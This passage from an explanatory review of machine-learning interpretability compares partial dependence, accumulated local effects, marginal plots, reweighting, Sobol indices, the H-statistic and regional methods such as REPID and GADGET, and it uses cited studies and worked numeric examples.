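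Their method also works through the paths of the tree, but it calculates the shares from the whole dataset. A leaf determines a case's prediction only if the case meets every condition on the path to it. In the example, the program goes through the data once and finds that 50 of the 100 applicants have no missed payment. The PD for a high income is then 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.70, and the program doesn't have to run the model on altered copies of the applicants. For another income, it only has to check which side of the split the value falls on. The running time therefore grows with the number of cases plus the number of grid values, whereas in the ordinary method it grows with their product.

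To cover all the features in one run, the program also builds a small table with the first grid value of every feature in the first row, the second in the second row, and so on. It then subtracts the model's mean prediction from each PD value, so a path that never splits on income contributes nothing to the income curve and the program can skip it. Adding the mean back at the end gives the ordinary PD.

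Wettenstein and colleagues timed the method on a fraud-detection dataset with 472,432 rows and 397 features, using a model of 100 trees with up to six levels of splits. They compared it with scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, and with FastPD, a 2025 algorithm that also exploits the structure of trees. These are the times on an ordinary processor for all the features together:

| Curves | scikit-learn | FastPD | Woodelf++ |
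|---|---|---|---|
| 5 grid values | 58.5 minutes | 99 seconds | 14.5 seconds |
| 10 grid values | 112.4 minutes | 99 seconds | 15.2 seconds |
| 100 grid values | 19 hours (estimate) | 99 seconds | 14.8 seconds |
| Every pair of features, 5 values each | 35 days (estimate) | 130 seconds | 19 seconds |

The paper's claim that Woodelf++ is up to five orders of magnitude faster than scikit-learn comes from the last row. Wettenstein and colleagues timed ten pairs of features and extrapolated to all 78,606, which is reasonable because each pair takes a similar amount of work. Most of the speedup comes from exploiting the structure of the trees, which FastPD also does. Woodelf++ is about six times faster than FastPD.

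Woodelf++'s speed advantage shrinks or disappears on small datasets. With 353 rows and five grid values, scikit-learn took 0.25 seconds and Woodelf++ took 0.39. Friedman's approximation is also still faster where it is good enough. Scikit-learn's version of it took 3.3 seconds on the fraud data with five grid values. Woodelf++'s running time roughly doubles with each additional level of splits. In a separate test, it rose from 11 seconds at six levels to 142 at ten. The method therefore suits boosted models with shallow trees better than random forests with very deep ones. Neural networks have no tree paths, so they still need the ordinary method.

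The speed makes a more accurate plot practical. A tree model's prediction changes only where the feature crosses a split point, so a curve computed at every split point captures every change. Wettenstein and colleagues call this a full PDP. In their example, a fraud model has learned to assign a higher risk to people who leave their salary at a form's default value of 60,000. An evenly spaced grid of 1,000 values might miss the spike at that number. For transaction amounts in the fraud data, 66 split points gave the exact curve, while 100 evenly spaced values did not.

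### Training a network to have a given curve

Analysts normally compute PD after training. Claes, Geurts and Huynh-Thu (2026), in *Steering Neural Network Training through Interpretable Constraints Based on Partial Dependence*, use it during training to build an expert's knowledge into a neural network. An engineer may know, for example, that the strength of concrete grows roughly with the logarithm of its age. If age acts additively, or multiplies the effect of everything else, the PD curve must have the form a × ln(age) + b, even if a and b are unknown.

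The training procedure then minimizes

(1 − λ) × prediction error + λ × PD error

The prediction error is the mean squared difference between predictions and outcomes. The PD error is the mean squared difference between the network's PD curve and the expert's curve at chosen points. The weight λ lies between 0 and 1, and Claes and colleagues pick the value that gives the smallest prediction error on separate validation data. When a and b are unknown, the procedure first fits the expert's formula to the outcomes. It then trains the network towards that curve and occasionally adjusts a and b to the network's current PD curve.

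Claes and colleagues tried two ways of choosing the points. One uses the feature values that occur in the training data. The other spaces the points evenly over the whole range of interest, including parts with no training cases.

They tested both on a dataset of 1,030 concrete samples, training on only 100, 50 or 25 of them. The logarithmic constraint reduced the prediction error, most of all with the smallest training sets. With 100 samples, the unconstrained network did about as well. They then removed all concrete older than 15 days from the training data and tested the networks on older samples. Unconstrained networks predicted these badly. Constraining the curve only at ages in the training data improved predictions a little with 100 samples and made them worse with fewer. Constraining it at evenly spaced points kept the error close to what it had been without the gap in the data. An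 experiment that predicted the pH of inland waters from alkalinity and other features gave a similar result.

The benefit of the constraint depends on how hard the relationship is to learn. In one simulated problem, where the curve bends sharply, constrained networks trained on 50 cases were about as accurate as, or better than, unconstrained ones trained on 300. In another, constraining two features with straight-line effects made very little difference, because the network learned those effects without the constraint.

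Claes and colleagues also gave the network the wrong formula, a square root of age instead of a logarithm. Within the range of the training data, networks constrained by this formula were no better than unconstrained ones. For concrete older than any in the training data, the wrong formula with evenly spaced points helped almost as much as the right one. Both formulas rise and gradually level off, and outside the data even a roughly correct shape helped. The experiments don't include the harder test of a formula that falls with age.

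The method makes training slower because the program has to recompute the partial dependence curve repeatedly, averaging over many cases each time. Claes and colleagues suggest averaging over a random sample of cases, and don't expect the slowdown to matter much for the small datasets they have in mind.

They also report that the trained networks' PD curves match the expert's knowledge. The procedure optimizes for this match, so it is not independent evidence that the network found the relationship in the data. The lower error on new cases is better evidence that the constraint helped.

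The constraint applies only to the average curve. In Goldstein's example, a network could meet a constraint that the average curve for X2 be flat while its individual curves had slopes of +5 or −5. Claes and colleagues propose constraining individual curves as future work, for problems where the effects differ between cases and would cancel in the average.

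## When features move together: marginal plots and accumulated local effects

To compute partial dependence at a high income, an analyst gives that income to every applicant, including those with four missed payments. If high earners rarely miss payments, many of these altered applicants are unlike anyone the lender has seen. Hooker and Mentch give a more extreme example in *Please Stop Permuting Features An Explanation and Alternatives* (2019). If a model's features include gender and pregnancy status, studying pregnancy this way uses predictions for pregnant men as often as for pregnant women.

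Extrapolation means using a model on combinations of features unlike any in its training data. The training data do not constrain the model's predictions for such combinations, so two models can make the same predictions for every real case and still have different PD curves.

Apley and Zhu (2016) illustrate the problem with 200 simulated cases in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*. Both features run from about 0 to 1, and x2 equals x1 apart from a little noise. Cases with x1 near 0.3 have x2 roughly between 0.15 and 0.45, but the PD at x1 = 0.3 averages predictions over the whole range of x2. About 70 percent of those predictions are for points outside the band of data.

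They set the outcome to x1 + x2² and fitted a decision tree with 100 leaves. The PD curve for x1 was much too high at the low end, because the tree overestimated the outcome where x1 is low and x2 is high, a region with no data. They then added noise to the outcome and trained 50 neural networks, each on a new sample. The networks predicted held-out cases about as well as the noise allowed, yet many of their PD curves were too inaccurate to be useful. Held-out cases come from the same narrow band as the training cases, so a test score doesn't measure how accurate predictions are outside it.

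### How models behave away from the data

Hooker and Mentch make the same objection to individual curves and to permutation importance, a popular measure of how much a model's error rises when an analyst shuffles one feature's values among the cases. All three methods change a feature without regard to the others and then run the original model.

Hooker and Mentch tested the score on a simulated outcome, a weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise. Five features had a weight of 1, one had a weight of 0, and the rest had weights of 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5. With 2,000 cases and independent features, a linear regression, a random forest and a neural network all ranked the features correctly. They then gave two of the features with a weight of 1 a correlation of 0.9. The forest and the network ranked these two above the other three with the same weight, and often above the feature with a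 weight of 1.2. The linear regression still ranked all the features correctly, since a straight line keeps the same slope outside the data. The errors therefore require both correlated features and a flexible model, a combination that is very common in practice. In a variant with up to 5,000 cases, more data reduced the overstatement but did not remove it when the correlation was high.

A simpler simulation shows where the errors come from. The outcome depends only on x1, but x2 is strongly correlated with x1. Inside the band of data, the forest's predictions hardly change with x2. In an empty corner, each tree predicts the average outcome of the training cases in the leaf that extends into that corner, and those cases may lie at either end of the band. Changing x2 there changes the forest's prediction, even though x2 has no effect on the outcome. The neural networks' problem was instead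 that their predictions away from the data varied widely from one training sample to the next.

In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) repeated the ten-feature simulation with other software. The scores of the two correlated features rose for the random forest, but for the neural network they stayed close to their values for independent features. The distortion therefore depends on the model and how it was trained.

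Shuffling one feature can create unrealistic cases for which a model's predictions are badly wrong. Borgonovo and colleagues fitted three models to the Boston housing data. A linear regression with a term for every pair of features explained 92 percent of the variance in the test set, more than the neural network or the random forest. But when they shuffled the share of land zoned for large lots, the regression's mean squared error rose by about 220. Guessing the average price for every district would give an error of only about 84. When they restricted the shuffling to keep the altered cases close to real ones, the error rose by only 0.72.

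They found the same problem in SHAP, a widely used method for estimating Shapley values. The regression predicted a price of $6,000 for an entry whose actual price was $8,800. To explain that prediction, SHAP ran the regression on altered copies of the entry, and one copy got a predicted price of about −$1 million. The random forest was much less affected because its predictions are averages of observed prices, so they can be wrong but can't fall outside the observed range.

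Importance scores that avoid extrapolation take more work. The analyst can retrain the model without the feature, retrain it on shuffled values, or draw new values from a second model of how the feature depends on the others. In hourly bike-rental data, Hooker and Mentch found that ordinary shuffling made temperature look important, while shuffling and retraining made it look quite unimportant. The retrained random forest could presumably use other features with much the same information. In the later journal version, *Unrestricted permutation forces extrapolation*, Hooker, Mentch and Zhou write that a sound score requires "at least one more model".

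### The marginal plot

A marginal plot uses no altered cases at all. It shows the average prediction among cases that actually have a given value of the feature:

M(x1) = E[f(X) | X1 = x1]

In practice, the analyst averages the predictions for cases whose x1 is close to the chosen value. Some software, including the gbm package for boosted trees, confusingly uses "marginal plot" for partial dependence.

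The marginal plot is the projection of the model onto one feature in the strict, least-squares sense. Suppose you had to replace f with a function g of x1 alone and wanted the smallest possible mean squared difference between them. For any g,

E[(f(X) − g(X1))²] = E[(f(X) − M(X1))²] + E[(M(X1) − g(X1))²]

There is no cross term because f − M averages zero at every value of x1. The first term on the right does not depend on g, and the second is zero when g = M, so no other curve predicts the model's output better from x1 alone.

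If x1 is independent of the other features, their distribution is the same at every value of x1, so conditioning on X1 = x1 changes nothing and M(x1) equals PD(x1). If the features are dependent, PD is the projection for an artificial population in which x1 is independent of the other features.

Friedman pointed out that this kind of average credits a feature with the effects of other features correlated with it. If a lender's model uses only missed payments, and high earners miss fewer of them, the marginal plot for income rises even though the model ignores income. Apley and Zhu compare this to omitted-variable bias, the error in a regression that leaves out a relevant variable. In their tree experiment, the marginal plots for x1 and x2 were nearly identical, although one true effect is a straight line and the other a parabola. A marginal plot is still the right curve for a lender who wants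 to know how the model scores high earners as a group, but it doesn't show how much of the score is due to their income.

Trimming the individual curves does not solve the problem. Hooker and Mentch draw each curve as a solid line only over the values that are plausible given the case's other features. This makes a single curve easier to read, though the analyst has to estimate the plausible range. But averaging only the solid parts would use different cases at each value of x1, and Hooker and Mentch warn that this could attribute to x1 changes that are due to x2.

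Another remedy goes back to Hooker's earlier work. The analyst looks for a function of x1 and a second function of all the other features whose sum comes as close as possible to the model, weighting each region by how much data it contains. The second function captures the effects of features correlated with x1, so the first doesn't include them. But the analyst has to estimate both functions together, along with the density of the data, which is hard when there are many features.

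### Accumulated local effects

Apley and Zhu's solution, accumulated local effects (ALE), also compares cases that have similar values of the feature. It averages changes in the prediction instead of the predictions themselves. To compute the curve for one feature:

1. Divide the range of the feature into K bins with edges z0, z1, ..., zK.
2. Make two copies of each case. Set the feature to the lower edge of the case's bin in one copy and to the upper edge in the other, and leave the other features alone.
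3. Run the model on both copies and subtract the first prediction from the second.
4. Average these differences within each bin.
5. Add up the averages, starting from the lowest bin.
6. Subtract a constant from the whole curve so that it averages zero over the cases.

Before the last step, the height of the curve at x is

A(x) = Σ (1/n_k) × Σ [f(z_k, others of case i) − f(z_(k−1), others of case i)]

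The inner sum runs over the n_k cases in bin k, and the outer sum runs over the bins from the first to the one that contains x. For a smooth model, the result approaches an integral as the bins become narrower and the dataset grows:

A(x) = ∫ E[slope of f in x1 | X1 = z] dz

The integral runs from the lowest value of the feature up to x. The estimate uses differences rather than slopes, so it also works for trees, whose predictions change in steps.

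The subtraction in step 3 removes the direct contribution of the correlates. Both copies have the same other features, so for the model x1 + x2² the difference is

(z_k + x2²) − (z_(k−1) + x2²) = z_k − z_(k−1)

and x2 disappears. For any additive model, ALE recovers each feature's own contribution up to a constant, as PD does.

ALE needs two predictions per case, or 2n for n cases, regardless of the number of bins. PD needs K × n predictions for a grid of K values, which is 25 times as many when K is 50. For a surface showing two features, ALE needs 4n predictions and PD needs K² × n, which is 625 times as many for the same K. On a laptop, with 17,393 cases and K = 100, Apley and Zhu computed each ALE curve or surface in under a second. A PD curve took about five seconds and a PD surface about eight minutes.

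Apley and Zhu place the bin edges at quantiles, so that each bin contains about the same number of cases. With K = 100, the bins in their large example hold about 174 cases each. Narrower bins keep the copies closer to real cases but leave fewer differences to average, which makes the curve noisier. Quantile bins are wider where cases are scarce, typically at the ends of the range, so the copies there move furthest from the data. If a feature has unordered categories, the analyst has to choose an order for them first, because the method compares neighbouring categories.

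### A worked example

An example is the model f = x1 + x2 with four cases in which x2 is close to x1. Each of the bins 0 to 1, 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 4 contains one case.

| x1 | x2 | Prediction | Prediction at lower edge | Prediction at upper edge | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 1.4 | 2.9 | 2.4 | 3.4 | 1 |
| 2.5 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 4.4 | 5.4 | 1 |
| 3.5 | 3.6 | 7.1 | 6.6 | 7.6 | 1 |

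Adding up the differences gives 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 at the five bin edges. Subtracting the curve's average over the cases, 2.5, centres it, so it runs from −2.5 to 1.5. Its slope is 1, the weight of x1 in the model.

The mean of x2 is 2, so the PD is x1 + 2, which also has a slope of 1. The marginal plot goes through the four actual predictions, from 1.1 to 7.1, with an average slope of 2. When x1 is one unit higher, x2 is also about one unit higher, so the marginal plot shows their combined effect as if it came from x1 alone.

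We can change the model only where there are no data, by adding 20 to the prediction whenever x2 exceeds x1 by more than 2. The predictions for the four real cases stay the same, so no test on similar cases would reveal the change.

| x1 | Marginal plot, before and after | PD before | PD after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.1 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| 1.5 | 2.9 | 3.5 | 8.5 |
| 2.5 | 4.9 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 3.5 | 7.1 | 5.5 | 5.5 |

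On the PD curve, high values of x1 now appear to lower the prediction. The ALE curve doesn't change, because in all eight copies x2 exceeds x1 by 0.6 at most. With a single bin from 0 to 4, though, two of the copies with x1 set to 0 would fall in the altered region, and the ALE curve would drop by 6 over the range instead of rising by 4. ALE avoids extrapolation only if the bins are narrow compared with the spread of the other features.

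The spread can be so small that no bin is narrow enough. A model that predicts 2 × x1 and ignores x2 gives 1, 3, 5 and 7 for the four cases, each within 0.1 of the original prediction. A learning algorithm trained on noisy data could produce either model. The ALE curve for x1 has a slope of 2 for this model and 1 for the original. Both slopes are correct, but the difference reflects an arbitrary choice between two nearly identical features. The marginal plot has an average slope of 2 for both models.

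Apley and Zhu's largest example has features that move together almost this closely. They trained a neural network to predict hourly bike rentals in Washington, D.C., from the weather, the time and the date. The features include temperature and "feeling temperature", which accounts for factors such as humidity. On the ALE curve for feeling temperature, predicted rentals rise up to about 26°C and then fall, while on the PD curve they keep rising, even above 40°C.

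The PD curve correctly averages the network's predictions, but it includes predictions for hours that don't occur, such as an hour in January with a feeling temperature of 40°C. Nobody needs to know those predictions, which is a good reason to prefer the ALE curve. Apley and Zhu prefer it because it makes more sense, given that few people want to cycle in such heat. That is a weaker reason, because both curves describe the network's predictions and not how cyclists behave.

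### Reweighting cases instead of altering them

An analyst can also change how much each case counts without altering its values. In *Entropic Variable Projection for Model Explainability and Interretability*, Bachoc, Gamboa and colleagues (2018) choose a target for the mean of one feature, such as an average income of 50,000. They then weight the cases to produce this mean while keeping the distribution as close as possible to the original, which is the "projection" in the title. They measure closeness by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard way to quantify how far one distribution is from another.

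The solution gives case i a weight proportional to exp(ξ × xᵢ), where xᵢ is the case's value for the feature. A positive ξ gives more weight to cases with high values, and a negative ξ gives more weight to cases with low values. The program quickly finds the ξ that produces the target mean by minimizing a convex function. It then takes the weighted average of the predictions and repeats the calculation for other target means to draw a curve.

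The credit model from the earlier sections scores three applicants with incomes of 20, 40 and 60 thousand and two, one and no missed payments, respectively. Their scores are 0.02, 0.27 and 0.88. To raise the average income from 40 to 50 thousand, the method gives the applicants 12, 27 and 62 percent of the weight (rounded). This raises the average score from 0.39 to 0.62.

Adding 10 to each applicant's income, without changing their missed payments, would raise the average score to only 0.50. The reweighted figure is higher because reweighting also lowers the average number of missed payments, from 1 to 0.5. Like the marginal plot, the method mixes the effect of income with the effects of features correlated with it.

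Bachoc and colleagues consider it an advantage that their method preserves the correlations between features. This helps a lender that expects richer customers next year, because those customers will probably also miss fewer payments, and the curve includes that effect. The curve is less useful for finding out how income alone affects the model's prediction.

The method is fast because it needs no new predictions. Bachoc and colleagues applied it to a neural network that recognizes handwritten digits, treating each of the 784 pixels as a feature. With 10,000 images, the analysis took about nine seconds on a laptop.

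Because real cases have known outcomes, unlike altered copies, the same weights can also show how a model's error rate changes. Bachoc and colleagues tried this with three classifiers that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They reweighted a test set of about 6,400 people to move the mean of each feature between its 5th and 95th percentiles in 21 steps. The share of people predicted to have high incomes rose with education. It also rose with age at first, but not at higher ages. The classifiers made more mistakes when people with more education or longer working hours were given more weight.

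Reweighting can't move a feature's average outside the observed range. As the target average approaches the highest or lowest observed value, a few cases get nearly all the weight, and the curve describes little more than those cases. The horizontal axis shows the mean of a population rather than one person's value, so the curve doesn't show the effect of giving an applicant a certain income.

### Importance scores from ALE bins

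Borgonovo and colleagues use the bins of an ALE plot to compute importance scores. An ALE program already calculates a difference in predictions for each case, so the scores require no further runs of the model. Squaring the differences keeps positive and negative effects from cancelling, which could otherwise hide an important feature.

The total-ALE score is half the average squared difference across a case's bin. The derivative-based score uses slopes, which are the same differences divided by the width of the bin. It is the average squared slope multiplied by the ratio of the feature's variance to the output's variance.

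Both scores had mixed results in the ten-feature simulation. Borgonovo and colleagues compared them with a benchmark that measures what a feature contributes beyond the information in the others. When x1 and x2 have a correlation of 0.9, each adds little information beyond the other, and their benchmark value falls from 0.167 to 0.033, compared with 0.176 for the other three features with a weight of 1.

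The total-ALE scores were far from the benchmark in both value and ranking, and Borgonovo and colleagues conclude that extrapolation still affects them. For a linear function, however, bin size is enough to explain the low values. With a weight of 1 and K equal bins between 0 and 1, every difference is 1/K, so the score is 1/(2K²), or 0.005 with 10 bins and 0.00005 with 100. Borgonovo and colleagues acknowledge that the scores are sensitive to the choice of bins.

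The derivative-based score ranked x1 and x2 equally with the other three features that have a weight of 1, as if all the features were independent. This ranking correctly reflects how strongly the model responds to x1, because the five features have the same weight, but it is wrong if the analyst wants to know what x1 adds once x2 is known.

Borgonovo and colleagues got closer to the benchmark with a restricted form of shuffling, the one that reduced the error in the Boston data. They first transform each feature to have a normal distribution. Then they predict the transformed feature from the others, shuffle only the prediction errors, add them back to the predictions and reverse the transformation. The altered values stay within the observed range and close to plausible combinations. Borgonovo and colleagues prove that the altered cases follow the original distribution if the transformed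 features are jointly normal. In the simulation, the linear regression and the neural network nearly matched the benchmark, while the random forest's scores varied more.

### What ALE gives up

An ALE curve joins together local effects from different cases, whereas a PD curve averages individual curves. In the lender's data, the rise between incomes of 20,000 and 30,000 comes from low earners, many of whom have missed payments, and the rise between 60,000 and 70,000 comes from high earners with few missed payments. The curve therefore doesn't follow any one applicant across the whole income range. Apley and Zhu warn against reading it as the effect of varying one feature over its whole range while holding the others fixed. They say this reading is wrong even for an additive model, because such a change would take the case far outside the data.

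The shape of an ALE curve can differ from that of every individual curve. Apley and Zhu give the example f = x1 × x2, where both features follow a standard normal distribution with correlation ρ. Each case's individual curve for x1 is a straight line with slope x2. Among cases with x1 = z, the average of x2 is ρz. Accumulating these slopes and centring the result gives

ALE(x1) = ½ρ(x1² − 1)

This is a parabola, although the model is linear in x1 for every case. The PD curve is flat, because x2 averages zero. Apley and Zhu suggest that the parabola might be more revealing, because when the features are positively correlated, a small increase in x1 tends to raise the prediction if x1 is positive and lower it if x1 is negative. But they consider the question of which curve is better largely academic, since neither makes sense without a plot of both features together.

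When a model multiplies a function of x1 by a function of the other features, ALE is guaranteed to recover the shape of the first function only if x1 is independent of the other features. PD does not require this independence.

ALE also doesn't show how a model behaves in regions without data. A lender's model will score an applicant with a high income and four missed payments even if the training data barely covered such cases. An auditor who wants to know how the model treats unusual applicants has to query it with inputs like these.

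Hooker and Mentch suspect that counterfactual explanations may also rely on extrapolation, though they did not investigate it. If a lender tells an applicant that an income of 50,000 would have been enough, that can be true of the model even if no past applicant resembles her altered record. But the data may not support the model's prediction for that record, and her individual curve won't show whether they do unless the lender marks which parts of the curve have data nearby.

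## When the effect of a feature depends on other features

When features interact, a single PD or ALE curve cannot describe a feature's effect for every case. An analyst then needs to know how much the curve leaves out and which other features the effect depends on.

### Splitting a model into terms

The usual starting point is Hoeffding's decomposition, which writes the model as a sum:

f(x) = g0 + Σ gj(xj) + Σ gjk(xj, xk) + ... + g12...p(x1, ..., xp)

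Here g0 is a constant, gj is the main effect of one feature, and gjk is what a pair of features adds beyond their main effects. The sum continues with terms for three features, four features and so on, up to one term for all p features. Machine-learning researchers call this the functional ANOVA decomposition, after the analysis of variance in statistics. Scholbeck and colleagues point out that in sensitivity analysis it is called the high-dimensional model representation.

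Without further conditions, the terms are not unique. For example, you could add x1 to g12 and subtract it from g1, and the sum would be the same. If the features are independent, the terms become unique when every term except the constant must average zero over each of its own features, whatever the values of its other features. So g12 must average zero over x1 at every value of x2, and over x2 at every value of x1.

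This condition connects the decomposition to partial dependence. Averaging the model over every feature except x1 removes every term that contains another feature, which leaves

PD(x1) = g0 + g1(x1)

The main effect is therefore the PD curve, shifted so that it averages zero. For two features, the same averaging gives

PD(x1, x2) = g0 + g1(x1) + g2(x2) + g12(x1, x2)

Suppose that in the credit model from the earlier sections, income is either 30 or 50 thousand, applicants have one missed payment or none, and the four combinations are equally common. The constant is the mean prediction, 0.405. Income adds or subtracts 0.211, missed payments add or subtract 0.095, and the interaction adds or subtracts 0.020. For an income of 30 thousand and one missed payment, the sum is 0.405 − 0.211 − 0.095 + 0.020 = 0.119, as before.

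### Sobol indices

When the features are independent, the terms are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the variance of the prediction. A Sobol index is the share of that variance due to one feature or a group of features. Two indices are in common use:

- The first-order index of xj is the variance of its main effect divided by the variance of the prediction. Its numerator is the variance of the feature's PD curve.
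- The total index of xj adds up the variances of all the terms that contain xj, including every interaction, and divides by the variance of the prediction.

In the small credit example, the first-order index is 0.82 for income and 0.17 for missed payments, and the interaction accounts for the remaining 0.01. The total indices, 0.83 and 0.18, sum to slightly more than 1 because both include the interaction.

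Both indices can be computed from the individual curves. The numerator of the first-order index is the variance of the average curve, while the numerator of the total index is the average of the individual curves' variances. Rises in some curves and falls in others can cancel when the curves are averaged, but not when their variances are.

Goldstein's counterexample, whose PD curve for X2 is flat, shows how large the difference can be. Without the noise, its formula comes to 0.2·X1 plus or minus 5·X2, depending on the sign of X3, and each feature has a variance of 1/3. The main effect of X1 has a variance of 0.04/3, the interaction of X2 and X3 has a variance of 25/3, and all the other terms are zero. Dividing by the total, 25.04/3, gives these indices:

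| Feature | First-order index | Total index |
|---|---|---|
| X1 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| X2 | 0 | 0.998 |
| X3 | 0 | 0.998 |

A flat PD curve can therefore hide nearly all of a feature's influence. With the 70/30 split considered earlier, the first-order index of X2 would be 0.16, but its total index would still be 0.998.

With 20 features, the decomposition has more than a million terms, so analysts usually estimate only the first-order and total indices. To estimate a feature's total index, they draw cases in which the features vary independently, redraw that feature in each case, and record the change in the prediction. Half the average squared change, divided by the variance of the predictions, estimates the index. With 1,000 cases and 20 features, a standard design needs 22,000 predictions to estimate all 40 indices.

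A total index far above the first-order index suggests that the feature's curve leaves out much of the feature's effect. The gap between the indices doesn't show which other features interact with it or how.

### Plotting two features at once

A PD surface for two features shows their interaction directly. In Goldstein's example, the surface for X2 and X3 consists of two planes that slope in opposite directions, one for negative X3 and one for the rest. Large main effects can make an interaction hard to see. Subtracting the two one-feature curves from the surface leaves only the interaction, up to a constant.

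*How Much Can We See?* gives an idea of how much a second feature improves a plot. To score a plot, it divides the mean squared difference between the plot and the predictions by the variance of the predictions, then subtracts the result from 1. For a random forest on the Boston housing data, the best one-feature curve, which shows the effect of the percentage of residents with low social status, scores 0.512. A surface for that feature and the number of rooms scores 0.759. Reaching 0.93 takes six features, too many for a single plot.

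Two-feature plots can also miss an interaction entirely. If f = x1 × x2 × x3 and the features are independent and each averages zero, every PD curve and every two-feature surface is flat. A model with 20 features also has 190 pairs, so an analyst needs some way to decide which to plot.

### The H-statistic

Friedman and Popescu proposed a score for this purpose, the H-statistic, in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles* (2008). To compute it for x1 and x2:

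1. Compute the PD surface for the pair and the PD curve for each feature, at the values that occur in the data.
2. Shift the surface and both curves so that each averages zero.
3. For each case, subtract the heights of the two curves from the height of the surface.
4. Square the remainders, add them up, and divide by the sum of the squared heights of the surface.

As a formula,

H² = Σ [PD(x1, x2) − PD(x1) − PD(x2)]² / Σ PD(x1, x2)²

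H² is 0 if the two features don't interact and 1 if the surface consists entirely of interaction. In Goldstein's example, H² is 1 for X2 and X3 and 0 for X1 and X2. Friedman and Popescu suggest computing it only for features that matter to the model, which reduces the number of pairs to check.

Another version measures how strongly one feature interacts with all the others together. It subtracts the feature's own PD curve and the joint PD of all the other features from the prediction, then divides the variance of the remainder by the variance of the prediction. When the features are independent, the result is exactly the total index minus the first-order index. This difference is 0.998 for Goldstein's X2.

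A model trained on noisy data will usually contain small accidental interactions, so an H² slightly above zero is weak evidence of a real interaction. *Fitting Prediction Rule Ensembles with R Package pre* (2017) describes Friedman and Popescu's solution, which is to train models on artificial datasets without interactions and see what values of H² result. The paper also warns against inferring interactions from the rules a model has learned, because a rule that mentions two features may reflect only the main effects of correlated features.

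H² can also change when the interaction doesn't, because its denominator depends on the main effects of the two features, as *REPID* (Herbinger, Bischl and Casalicchio, 2022) proves. For example, if f = a·x1 + a·x2 + x1·x2, and the features are independent and uniform between −1 and 1, then H² = 1/(1 + 6a²), which is 0.14 when a is 1 and 0.94 when a is 0.1.

In one simulation, x2 interacted twice as strongly with x1 as with x3, but the average H-statistic was close to 1 for both pairs because the main effects were small. An analyst who wants to rank interactions by size should therefore compare the numerators of the H-statistic.

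### Splitting the cases into regions

The H-statistic shows which features interact, but not how. Regional methods divide the cases into groups whose individual curves have nearly the same shape, and then draw a PD curve for each group. REPID does this for one feature at a time:

1. Compute the feature's individual curve for every case, and subtract each curve's own mean so that only its shape remains.
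2. Measure how much the curves disagree by adding up their squared distances from the average curve at every grid value.
3. For every other feature and every possible split point, divide the cases in two and add up the disagreement within the two groups.
4. Keep the split with the smallest sum, and repeat the procedure in each group until a stopping rule applies.

If the features are independent and the grid follows the feature's distribution, the disagreement in step 2 is proportional to the feature's total Sobol index minus its first-order index. In Goldstein's example, a single split at X3 = 0 separates the rising curves from the falling ones and removes all of the disagreement for X2.

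REPID also scores each splitting feature by the share of the original disagreement that its splits remove. Herbinger and colleagues used REPID to study how age affects predicted survival on the *Titanic*. They trained a random forest on 891 passengers. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy for survivors and for those who died, was 0.8. The overall PD curve falls until about age 20 and is flat afterwards.

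Dividing the data into regions with at most three levels of splits removed 64 percent of the disagreement between the curves. Sex accounted for 28 percentage points, passenger class for 17, fare for 13 and port of embarkation for 6. For men in the middle and lower classes, predicted survival drops steeply from infancy until somewhere between ages 20 and 30. For women in the upper or middle class, or with expensive tickets, it is high at every age and rises slightly until 30. For women in the lowest class with cheap tickets, it falls with age. The overall curve mostly reflects the pattern for men, so it does not describe women in first class.

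The remaining 36 percent is disagreement within the regions, so even the regional curves don't describe every passenger. More splits would reduce it, but would give the reader more curves to compare.

REPID produces different regions for each feature, which makes it hard to study several features together. GADGET, a later method, looks for splits that reduce the total disagreement across all the features of interest. In *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions*, Herbinger, Wright and colleagues (2023) tested it using a neural network and 500 cases from a formula much like Goldstein's. GADGET made one split, at about X3 = 0, which removed almost all the disagreement for all three features. The method also works with ALE and plots of Shapley values.

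They prove that GADGET can eventually remove all the disagreement if the analyst lets it split on every feature involved in the interactions. The proof assumes enough splits, but both methods choose one split at a time. Suppose x1 raises the prediction when x2 and x3 have the same sign and lowers it when they have opposite signs. If all four combinations of signs are equally common, splitting on the sign of x2 or x3 alone leaves each group with as many rising curves as falling ones. Splitting on both separates the rising curves from the falling ones, but a program that stops when the next split brings no improvement would stop before making either split.

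### What changes when features are correlated

The link between Sobol indices and PD curves requires the features to be independent. With or without independence, the numerator of the first-order index is the variance of E[f(X) | Xj], the curve shown in the marginal plot from the previous section. The numerator of the total index is the variance that remains in the prediction once all the other features are known, averaged over the cases. When Xj is correlated with other features, the first-order index includes their effects, and the total index is small because little variance remains once those features are known.

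Zhu and Apley (2025), in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, work this out for a linear model, f = β1x1 + β2x2 + β3x3. The features are normal with a variance of 1, x1 and x2 have correlation ρ, and x3 is independent of both. For x1, the numerators are

first-order: (β1 + ρβ2)²

total: β1²(1 − ρ²)

Suppose β1 and β2 are 1, β3 is 0.5 and ρ is 0.9. The total numerator for x1 is 0.19, about one nineteenth of the first-order numerator, 3.61, even though the total effect should include the first-order effect. The total numerator for x3 is 0.25, so a ranking by total index would put x3 above x1 and x2, although its coefficient is half as large as theirs.

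The Boston housing scores show a similar effect. If features are independent, the score for a PD curve equals the feature's first-order index, and the score for a surface is at least the sum of the scores for its two curves. The curves for residents' status and number of rooms score 0.512 and 0.410, a total of 0.922, but the surface scores only 0.759. The two features are probably correlated, so their curves account for some of the same differences between districts.

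Correlation also makes interactions harder to define. If x2 always equals x1, then x1 × x2 equals x1², and you can't tell from the data whether the model contains an interaction between two features or a curved effect of one. In 2007, Hooker proposed a weaker condition that makes the decomposition unique for dependent features too. Zhu and Apley consider the methods for computing this decomposition cumbersome, and say that people rarely use them to measure importance in machine-learning models.

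Correlated features also cause problems for the H-statistic and REPID. The H-statistic uses PD, so it relies on predictions for unrealistic cases. Its denominator also changes with the correlation, and in the REPID simulations H² fell for a pair of features when their correlation rose to about 0.9. REPID's measure of disagreement has no term that changes with correlation with the feature of interest. But REPID still uses individual curves, and if parts of those curves are extrapolated, it may split the cases according to differences that have no support in the data.

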